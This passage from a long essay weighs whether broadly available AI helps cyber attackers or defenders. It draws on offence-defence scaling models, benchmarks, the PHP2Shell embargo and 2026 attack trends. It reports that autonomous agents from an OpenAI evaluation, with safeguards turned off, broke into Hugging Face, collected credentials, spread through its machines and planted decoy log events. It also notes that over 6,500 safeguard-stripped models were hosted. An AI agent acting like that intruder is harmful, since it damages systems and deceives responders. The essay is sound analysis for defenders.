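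He also raises the possibility that the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. Only people with access to classified information would know whether it did. The agency both reads foreign communications and protects American ones, so it has a reason to keep a weakness secret and a reason to have it repaired. If it saw every finding first, it would have a hidden advantage over everyone whose messages it might want to read. People who trust the NSA may accept that to keep the findings from criminals, but people in other countries have less reason to.

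### When the secret comes out

The announcement of 2 December revealed an advantage without removing it. Everybody now knows that somebody can do more against today's encryption than the public research allows, but they don't know which methods to stop using first. Revealing an advantage in unreleased models doesn't remove it either. METR reported publicly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this didn't improve any other company's models.

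A fuller account would help people protect themselves, but it would also help attackers. If the companies published their methods, anyone could use them against every organisation that had not yet switched. Even a vague warning reveals information, as Valsorda's inference from the NSA's guidance shows. A malicious mathematician who reads it will know that there is something to find, which is often the most valuable hint, and roughly where to look.

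Exposure is more useful when people can respond quickly. A company that learns of a dormant loyalty in its accounting software can switch to a different model within days, but an army that learns of one in its command systems during a coup may have no replacement. Citizens who uncover a president's plan to seize power still need courts that will hear them and soldiers who will refuse orders.

When an encryption method turns out to be weak, the response is to replace it everywhere. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush through in months an upgrade that needs years of planning and testing, and will take down important systems in the process. The replacement also protects only messages sent after the upgrade. Anyone who recorded earlier encrypted messages can keep them until the old method is broken, and then read them all.

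## When the same capability helps attackers more than defenders

Equal knowledge of how to break a cipher does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The parity view relies on cases where a capability is as useful for defence as for attack. Software flaws are the most promising example, because someone who finds a flaw can help repair it as well as exploit it. Even there, equal capability may help attackers before it helps defenders.

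### What happens when both sides invest more

Some political scientists describe the offence-defence balance with a single ratio. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, so $6 million may not be just enough to defeat $2 million. The same reasoning applies to AI that everybody has, because giving everyone a better model is much like everyone putting in more effort.

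They give the example of a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers only half the border, so a defender that doubles its spending to complete the wall becomes much more than twice as hard to invade.

In their model of an invasion, equal growth in both armies first helps the attacker and then the defender. The front has ten points, each with room for one division per side, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker loses two tenths of a division where it strikes, and the other 0.8 gets through. With two or three divisions on each side, 1.2 divisions get through. With four it is 0.8 again, and with five nothing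 gets through, because larger armies leave fewer thinly defended points for the attacker to find.

### A program with a hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-day vulnerabilities. They treat the attacker as one party looking for flaws and the defender as the whole group of people who want them fixed. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker has found it and the defenders haven't.

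Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *a*. On average, the attacker finds 100*a* flaws and the defenders miss a fraction 1 − *a* of those, leaving 100*a*(1 − *a*) that only the attacker knows about.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open to the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Open to the attacker if defenders leave 10% of their finds unrepaired |
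|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

If a new model raises the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 50%, the number found only by the attacker nearly triples, although neither side has gained on the other in skill. Further improvement helps the defenders, but that number doesn't fall back to its original level until each side finds 90%.

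Defenders are better off if they search harder than the attacker, but the attacker's private stock of flaws still rises before it falls. If defenders always find twice as many flaws as the attacker, that stock peaks at 12.5% of all flaws, when the attacker finds a quarter of them and defenders find half. This supports Zuckerberg's demand that defenders have more computing power. It also means that a large majority of well-meaning searchers offers protection, provided they report what they find.

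A lone attacker may need only one flaw to break in. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the defenders have found 50 of them, the attacker has to find two to expect one that the defenders missed. The attacker has to find ten if the defenders have found 90, and all 100 if the defenders have found 99. So when the defenders have found half the flaws, an attacker can expect to succeed with a twenty-fifth of their effort. Even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, leaving an average of one that the defenders missed, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one such flaw. To bring that chance below 5%, both sides would have to find about 99.95%.

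The last column of the table allows for failed repairs. Attackers can use any flaw they find unless the defenders have both found and repaired it, which leaves 100*a*(1 − 0.9*a*) open. When both sides find every flaw, ten remain open, and better searching can't close them.

The 10% is an illustration, but it isn't outlandish. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's ability to find and repair flaws, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't completely remove the flaw. It also cites evidence that a company can take more than six months to patch 90% of its machines.

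### How far the model can be trusted

The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, which is unlikely if they use the same AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that separate searches with automated tools might find the same flaws more often than separate searches by people. This overlap would favour the defenders, who can repair whatever both sides find. Fifty defenders who search alike will find few more flaws than one would, but an attacker who also searches like them will find few flaws that they don't already know about.

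A test of ten inexpensive models suggests that the overlap between the flaws different models find is large. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 95 flaws that AI had already found in real programs. In four attempts with some background on the code, each model found between 38 and 65 of them. If the models' successes had been independent, we would expect all ten to find fewer than one flaw in common, and all ten to miss fewer than one. Instead, all ten found 21 of the flaws and all ten missed another 11, which is far too much overlap to be chance. The researchers did make the search easier by telling the models which files to examine, and they work for the security company whose AI originally found the flaws.

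Overlap helps defenders less when their AI is weaker than the attacker's. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes other models searching for six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos, again knowing which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with stronger models finding flaws that weaker ones can't.

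Unequal effort also reduces the overlap. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, one run of a model found on average 68% of what the same model found in four. A defender who runs the model once could therefore miss about a third of what an attacker finds in four runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known flaws that models found turned up in all five identical scans, but only 14% of their other reports did. Some of those other reports may have been false alarms, but if some were real, two people using the same model could easily find different flaws.

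The formula also assumes a fixed stock of flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows why this matters. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but its proof works for any finite list of *N* attacks. Suppose each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works, and defenders permanently fix what they find. The chance that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 100 attacks and a 10% chance per round, 73 rounds give at least a 95% chance of having stopped them all. If the list keeps growing, defenders can still stop each attack eventually, but they may never have stopped all of them at once.

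Programmers keep adding code, and nobody knows whether continued searching eventually finds all of a program's flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in flaws in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system, after years of audits.

A steady flow of new flaws can remove the early rise in the attacker's advantage. Suppose *g* new flaws appear each month and each side finds any given flaw at a rate *p* per month. In the long run, the attacker will know *g*/(2*p*) flaws that the defenders don't. With ten new flaws a month and a rate of 10%, that is 50. If both sides become twice as fast, the number falls to 25 without rising first. But if AI also leads programmers to write twice as much code with the same number of mistakes per line, the number stays at 50. The early rise comes from a large stock of old flaws that neither side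 has found. The flaws Claude Mythos Preview found suggest that the world's software had such a stock in 2026.

Finally, the formula treats a flaw as closed the moment the defenders find it. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 90% of them, the defenders find 81 of the attacker's 90. An attacker who acts immediately can still use all 90. The attacker is left with nine only after people have installed every repair.

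*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this delay. Each flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers until defenders find and repair it. In the paper's starting case, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25 and repair them at an effective rate of 0.20, after allowing for the queue. On average, attackers exploit each flaw 34 times.

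The researchers then suppose that AI doubles the abilities of both sides. The effective repair rate rises to 1.20, but defenders find flaws at a rate of only 0.50, while the number of attackers grows at 0.55. The average number of exploits has no upper limit, because the few flaws that defenders overlook for very long attract enormous numbers of attackers. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite.

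This result depends on which steps AI speeds up. The growth rate of 0.15 is the difference between 0.40, the rate at which each attacker attracts another, and 0.25, the rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and moves on. Cosandal and colleagues double the first rate but not the second. If AI doubled both, their formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than 34. If new flaws also appeared twice as fast, everything would happen at double speed and the average would return to 34. Knowing that AI helps both sides equally is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. An AI that speeds up attackers' recruitment more than defenders' searches is dangerous even if everyone has it.

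### Gaps that defenders can't fill

Defenders gain in the end only if they can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship under missile fire can do this, because interceptors filling the sky would get in each other's way. If the attacker launches *A* missiles and the ship launches *D* interceptors, the expected number of hits is *QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If *P* is 90% and every surviving missile hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. Equal growth therefore helps the attacker at every stage.

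Telephone fraud may scale more like missile fire than like software attacks. If a filter stops 90% of fake calls, and both the criminals and the telephone company can handle a hundred times as many calls as before, a hundred times as many fake calls get through. In software, by contrast, once a flaw is fixed, repeated attempts to exploit it don't help the attacker. AI can improve the filter too, but the share of fake calls it misses would have to fall as fast as the number of calls rises to keep the number getting through from growing. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or access, and attacks with pathogens for later work, so the pattern they found in software is not a general law about AI.

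### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway, and on whether they can understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A state with its own researchers may be above this zone and a lone person below it, but an AI that does the difficult steps can lift that person into it.

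How much defenders benefit also depends on whether they would have known anyway and whether they can use what they learn. It also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

These factors explain why security researchers often publish software flaws after giving the maker time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch that removes the flaw within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, Matt Blaze, a security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Blaze knew of no complete remedy except to stop using master keys, and people would have had to change locks by hand all over the world. Some knowledge hardly helps defenders. As Shevlane and Dafoe note, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium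 doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" argues that AI would often be harder to defend against than a software flaw because it can imitate people. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That attack works because people recognise one another by voice, which no software patch can change. Detection offers limited protection. When the developers of Grover, a program that wrote fake news articles, kept only the articles that got past a detector, the detector had more trouble with them until it was retrained on many new examples. A detector for fake voices might also have to listen to everyone's calls. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though the other benefits of publication might still justify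 it.

In 2020 the debate was mostly about AI that wrote text or imitated voices. Models now also find flaws in programs, where a patch can spread quickly, so the contrast between AI and software is weaker than it was. But publishing a model that finds flaws doesn't show a program's maker exactly what to repair, as publishing a flaw does. Everyone can search with the model, and the maker learns of a flaw only if a defender finds it.

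Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask instead what the whole field should do. That is a good way to choose a rule for everyone, but it doesn't protect anybody if one company withholds its model and a rival releases a similar one the next month.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes factors that affect whether an AI system favors attackers or defenders. They include what the system can do, who may use it, how easily people can alter it, how its developer distributes it and what safeguards it has, as well as features of the surrounding society such as its laws and its conflicts with other countries. The paper treats society as a whole as the defender, which suits the question of broad access because releasing a model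 affects people who never use it. Corsi and colleagues note that people with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to defend themselves with AI, so a model open to everyone may still leave many people undefended.

Like Daly, Corsi and colleagues believe attackers often have the advantage because defenders have to protect everything. They put more weight on control of the tool than Shevlane and Dafoe, who put more on whether a remedy exists. They describe restricted access as a bottleneck that can limit both attack and defence, but they don't measure how much each factor counts. In their main example, disinformation, a model with broad knowledge helps some people write it and others detect it, and their scheme doesn't provide a way to tell which effect is larger.

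### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 27 July 2026, three days after Microsoft published the letter on open weights, Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply. He denied wanting to ban open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter. But he rejected the claim that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and thought the opposite at least as likely. For example, he worries that attackers could move much faster than defenders in biology.

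The letter claimed that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but Amodei was answering a stronger claim. Defenders may well need good models even if attackers gain more from the same models. In the example of the program with a hundred flaws, suppose that a weak AI finds 10% of the flaws and a strong one finds 50%. If both sides have the weak AI, the attacker knows 9 flaws that the defenders don't. If only the attacker gets the strong one, that number rises to 45. Giving it to the defenders as well lowers the number to 25, so the signatories are right that defenders need the strong AI once attackers have it. But 25 is still worse than the 9 when both sides had the weak AI, and if only the defenders had the strong one, the number would be 5.

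The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether attackers would get a comparable model anyway. If they would, withholding the model from defenders is a mistake. If they would get it only because someone published the weights, publication raises the number from 5 or 9 to 25. Where a rival's open-weight model is only a few months away, withholding the weights gives defenders a few months' head start, which is useful if they spend it on repairs.

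Amodei wants governments to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and says the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks they could settle whether a model favours attackers. The tests could help by measuring how well a model exploits flaws and how well it repairs them, but they can't measure how long a hospital takes to install a repair, which also affects the balance between attackers and defenders.

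A more direct experiment would give the same model to a team of attackers and a team of defenders, let them work on copies of a real company's network, and raise both budgets together. If the attackers' success rose and then fell, the model of the hundred flaws would be roughly right, and the experiment would show how much effort it takes to reach the turning point. If their success kept rising, the network would be more like the ship under missile fire. The defenders should have to get their repairs installed under ordinary working conditions, or the experiment would overstate their success.

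Evidence from outside the laboratory could also support one side. The letter's case would be stronger if, after the release of a powerful open-weight model, people repaired software flaws faster and attackers broke into fewer organisations, including those with few security staff. Amodei's case would be stronger if break-ins rose and stayed high long after defenders had the same model. Either trend would be hard to attribute to the open-weight model while closed models were improving too, so researchers would need to trace which models attackers and defenders had used.

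Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models had reached comparable autonomy within months in finding flaws and proving that they are real, which helps both attackers and defenders. Repairing flaws mainly helps defenders, but researchers have measured AI's ability to do this much less.

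## What has happened in cybersecurity

The parity view should be easiest to support in cybersecurity, because a single fix can protect millions of machines. Cybersecurity also has more evidence from real attacks than any other field.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed hackers were using AI in their operations, and that underground markets sold ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. They could not establish how much difference AI made to attackers. In November 2025, an AI developer had reported that an intruder automated 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

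Many kinds of attack were also becoming more common. One security company found that ten major families of ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to extort money, had taken 92.7% more data than before. But Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had probably contributed less to the theft of data and passwords than other causes had. Better detection could also explain some of the apparent rise. Laboratory tests left AI's role in real attacks uncertain, because most tested one skill at a time rather than a whole attack. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish without people.

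### Attacks since September

For several months the evidence looked good for defenders. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using frameworks that security testers had built for authorised break-ins, which let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself and try one way in after another. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored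 groups were using it.

The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster than human attackers who don't use them, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. They are also cheap to run, which the agency attributes largely to their wide availability together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission.

None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. A forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is encouraging, but it applies only to attacks that somebody noticed. The agency notes that today's frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. An attacker who quietly uses an unknown flaw is less likely to appear among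 the agency's cases or to be stopped by good practice.

The NCSC gave no number for the rise. The rise was in attacks where someone had recognised the use of AI, which ties it to AI more directly than a count of all break-ins would. But some attackers may have switched to AI from working by hand. For example, if total attacks rose from 100 to 120 a month while those using AI rose from 10 to 60, AI-assisted attacks would have increased sixfold and attacks as a whole by a fifth.

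According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, a 30-day month would bring about 1,550 reports, more than seven times the spring figure. The regulator counts organisations that discovered a breach and reported it, so one break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others could produce hundreds of reports. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the total also includes those that didn't.

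On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Britain's NCSC had expected such attacks on the UK within two years, according to its *Cyber chief*. The FBI's warning doesn't establish how many of the attackers broke in, or whether they would have done so without AI.

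None of these three sources isolates the effect of AI, because that would require knowing what the same attackers would have done without it. But agencies in three countries were looking at different things and noticed the change at about the same time, so the increase is probably real. The NCSC describes cheap tools that can run continuously, which makes AI a plausible cause of much of the increase.

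If so, this wave of attacks doesn't fit the parity view's first premise, that danger comes from relative advantage. The attackers the NCSC described had access to open models that anyone could download, or to hosted models that others were using too. They didn't need better AI than their victims, because the victims had left a key exposed and hadn't used any AI to look for it.

### The PHP flaws

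The most closely watched security fix of 2026 was to PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that had been in the language for more than a decade and let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

People had found one of the flaws without the help of a new model, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years, in 2024. Greig (2026) recounts what happened next in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, based on a statement by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. Nobody knew how to take over a server with the flaw, and each possible repair could break existing websites, give attackers a new way to crash them, or require the makers of many extensions to change their code together. The security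 team worked by consensus and couldn't agree. The few developers who understood that part of PHP well enough had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif built working exploits for the flaws with help from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI, the security company Wiz and others confirmed the findings. The researchers' main contribution on the older flaw was to show that a bug everyone had been able to put off was an emergency. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation has since used that phrase to describe the delay and has asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for the language's security.

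The people who knew about the exploits agreed to an embargo, keeping the flaws secret until everyone could install the repair. Embargoes matter because an attacker can compare a repaired program with the old one and see what changed. AI models can now turn such clues into exploits very quickly.

The embargo broke just before the planned release. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, of shipping the fixes early. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of exploitation justified the early release. Eric L. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that releasing early was the wrong decision. Tom's Hardware reported in *Devastated forum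 user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that a forum user had also broken the embargo by accident, unaware of any restrictions.

Nobody in this case leaked the secret to cause harm. The parity view relies on a large, well-meaning majority, but an embargo is harder to keep secret when more people know about it.

The foundation released the patches on 21 October. That day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline to be safe, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to theirs (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Many of the people responsible for servers spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

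Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release. The attacker behind the October attempt may have heard about the flaws from someone who knew, or may have found them independently. Independent discovery would be more worrying, because it would mean that the defenders' head start was already running out. OpenAI says that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's sighting is consistent with this, but an attacker who had used the flaws carefully for years might have left nothing for Amazon to see.

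The damage was much smaller than people had feared. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network, in attacks on targets in four countries. One breach reached a network linked to the US government. By the end of the month, Whittaker had written that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted".

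Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. Low damage could mean that the danger was never great, or that people patched their servers in time. The servers that nobody patched would be the best test. Attackers broke into decoy servers, which shows that the exploits worked, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The alarm was exaggerated if attackers leave most of the unpatched servers alone for a year, but not if investigators keep finding old break-ins on them.

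The case supports the premise that people can defend themselves with the same capability that others use to attack. A model that was good at building exploits led to the repair of a dangerous flaw after two years of delay. But the case does not support equal access, because OpenAI's restrictions gave defenders a head start of seven to twelve weeks, from the discovery in August to the release of the patches. If everyone had received the model in August, a criminal could have built the exploit while PHP's developers were still deciding how to fix the flaw.

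### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, restrictions hindered defenders when Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, found an intruder in its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in with a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, and nobody had reported an attack of that kind by February. OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that the incident had come from its own evaluation of its models, so no malicious person was behind it. The responders didn't know that and had to treat it as an attack.

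AI helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. The company uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals stood out. The responders then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events, some of which the intruder had created as decoys.

The responders first tried to analyse the attack using leading models through commercial services. This required submitting real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that had controlled the agents. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the same material could come from somebody investigating a break-in or somebody planning one, and the safeguards could not distinguish the two.

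The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours rather than the usual days. Because they ran the model themselves, they did not have to send the stolen credentials recorded in the log outside the company.

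*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. The attacking agents ran on a model whose safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the test, while the people investigating them ran into refusals. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that overly strict safeguards could hamper defenders in this way.

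He is right about the imbalance, but the responders didn't need the strongest model. GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed models and still did the job because it would process the log. Zuckerberg's claim that Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities goes beyond the company's account, which doesn't credit any model with the repairs.

Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for security professionals, similarly warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

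Providers could also approve responders in advance and loosen the safeguards for them, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for some organisations. The model would then read the log, but responders would still have to send a file full of stolen credentials to an outside company. Advance approval would also do little for a company that first learns it needs approval during a weekend attack. Open-weight models have a practical limit too, since a small business may lack the hardware to run a large model or anyone who knows how to use it on an attack log.

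Some of the response did not involve models. The intruder had spread over a weekend, when a better model would not by itself have brought in staff to respond. After the incident, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Open weights also help attackers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July, the month of the intrusion, Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Nobody has published a count of the attacks that used them, though the NCSC's account of cheap open models suggests that the number isn't small. We can't yet tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights, because the evidence is one well-documented case of defensive use and an unmeasured trend among attackers.

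### Proofs that don't depend on the attacker

On 22 October, the day after the PHP patches, Anthropic announced a different sort of defence in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). It said that, in work with a partner, Theorem, its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

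A formal proof shows that a program works on every input the proof covers, not just the inputs someone tested, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for almost any software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

Proofs about software would change the contest between attackers and defenders, because even an attacker with a secret, stronger model can't find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out. This protection doesn't require broad access to advanced AI. One company with one unreleased model could prove a software library safe, and everybody who used the library would benefit.

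The proofs so far fall well short of showing that software is secure. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs (which do one thing at a time) built from a library used with RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof doesn't cover flaws that appear only when two parts of a program run at once, or only with longer inputs. A program that never crashes can still let in someone with the wrong password, if its designers made that mistake and nobody asked for a proof about passwords. A proof that a program carries out a cipher correctly doesn't protect against weaknesses in the cipher's mathematics, which the cryptography findings of 2026 showed in some ciphers.

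No proof about the code would have stopped the attackers who found a forgotten key, because the key wasn't a flaw in the code. Programmers also have to redo a proof when they change the code it covers, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use. The October proofs are the best evidence yet that AI could make most of the world's code verifiably secure, as Zuckerberg expects, but much work is left.

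### When repairs cause the damage

Until then, people have to keep installing patches, which can break things. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is one official's explanation of one outage, so it doesn't justify blaming the whole week's outages on hurried patching. It does show that hurried patching can cause outages, even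 at an agency with a great deal of technical skill.

Faster attacks make it reasonable to accept more of these outages. Suppose an unpatched company has a 0.1% chance each day of a break-in that would cost it $10 million, an expected loss of $10,000 a day. If it installs the patch untested, it has a 2% chance of an outage costing $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. Testing that removes the risk of an outage is therefore worth a delay of up to two days. If AI raises the daily chance of a break-in to 1%, the expected loss from waiting rises to $100,000 a day, and the same testing is worth a delay of up to about five hours.

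The company is worse off either way, even though it has done nothing wrong and may have the same AI as its attackers. AI could also shorten the testing and so reduce the loss.

### Fast and slow repairers

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's article that month. An attacker's agent can fail 99 times out of 100 and waste only some computing power, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down one machine in a hundred may do more harm than the attack would have. Chismon expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that defenders in critical sectors need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers don't.

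Large organisations can deal with this better than small ones because they have staff to watch for new patches, a list of the software they run, and spare machines for testing. A small firm may have a website that nobody has looked at since it was set up years ago. In the PHP case, the foundation issued patches only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, so server owners with older versions had to upgrade first or get a fix elsewhere. The NCSC warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses.

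Suppose 1,000 large organisations and 9,000 small ones use the same program. The large ones install a patch within a day, and the small ones take 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit, each small organisation is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, each small organisation is exposed for 59 days, nearly twice as long, while the large ones are still not exposed. The small organisations would have to install the patch within 31 days to bring their exposure back down to 30 days.

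AI also makes small organisations more attractive targets. If breaking into a shop takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time and a criminal can expect to gain $200, the attack isn't worthwhile. If an agent can do the same work for $5, it becomes profitable to attack that shop and thousands of others like it. Many organisations have relied on being unprofitable to attack, and the cheap frameworks that the NCSC describes are removing that protection.

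Giving each shop the strongest model wouldn't do much about this, because shop owners have no time to run it. Organisations of this size would benefit far more from a hosting company that repairs ten thousand websites in one night, or from software that updates itself. The premise that well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones is true here but not very useful, because most of the well-meaning people aren't doing anything about security.

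Defenders have better reasons for hope over a longer period. Record numbers of patches and the first large set of proofs reduce the stock of old flaws, as does replacing old servers. In the model of the hundred flaws, danger can rise early and then fall. The autumn of 2026 could be the start of such a rise, but three months of attacks can't show where it will peak. The attackers in the NCSC's account also mostly used weaknesses that the model leaves out, such as misplaced keys and machines connected without protection. People keep creating these weaknesses, so the danger from them will fall only if organisations find their own mistakes about as quickly as the attackers' agents do.

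## When one success is enough

Most victims of a cyberattack recover. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, and programmers can fix the flaw before the next attack, so defenders can lose many times and still be better off in the long run. But if one person could kill a large part of humanity, defenders would have to stop every attempt, and it wouldn't help them that everyone else was as powerful as the attacker.

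### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

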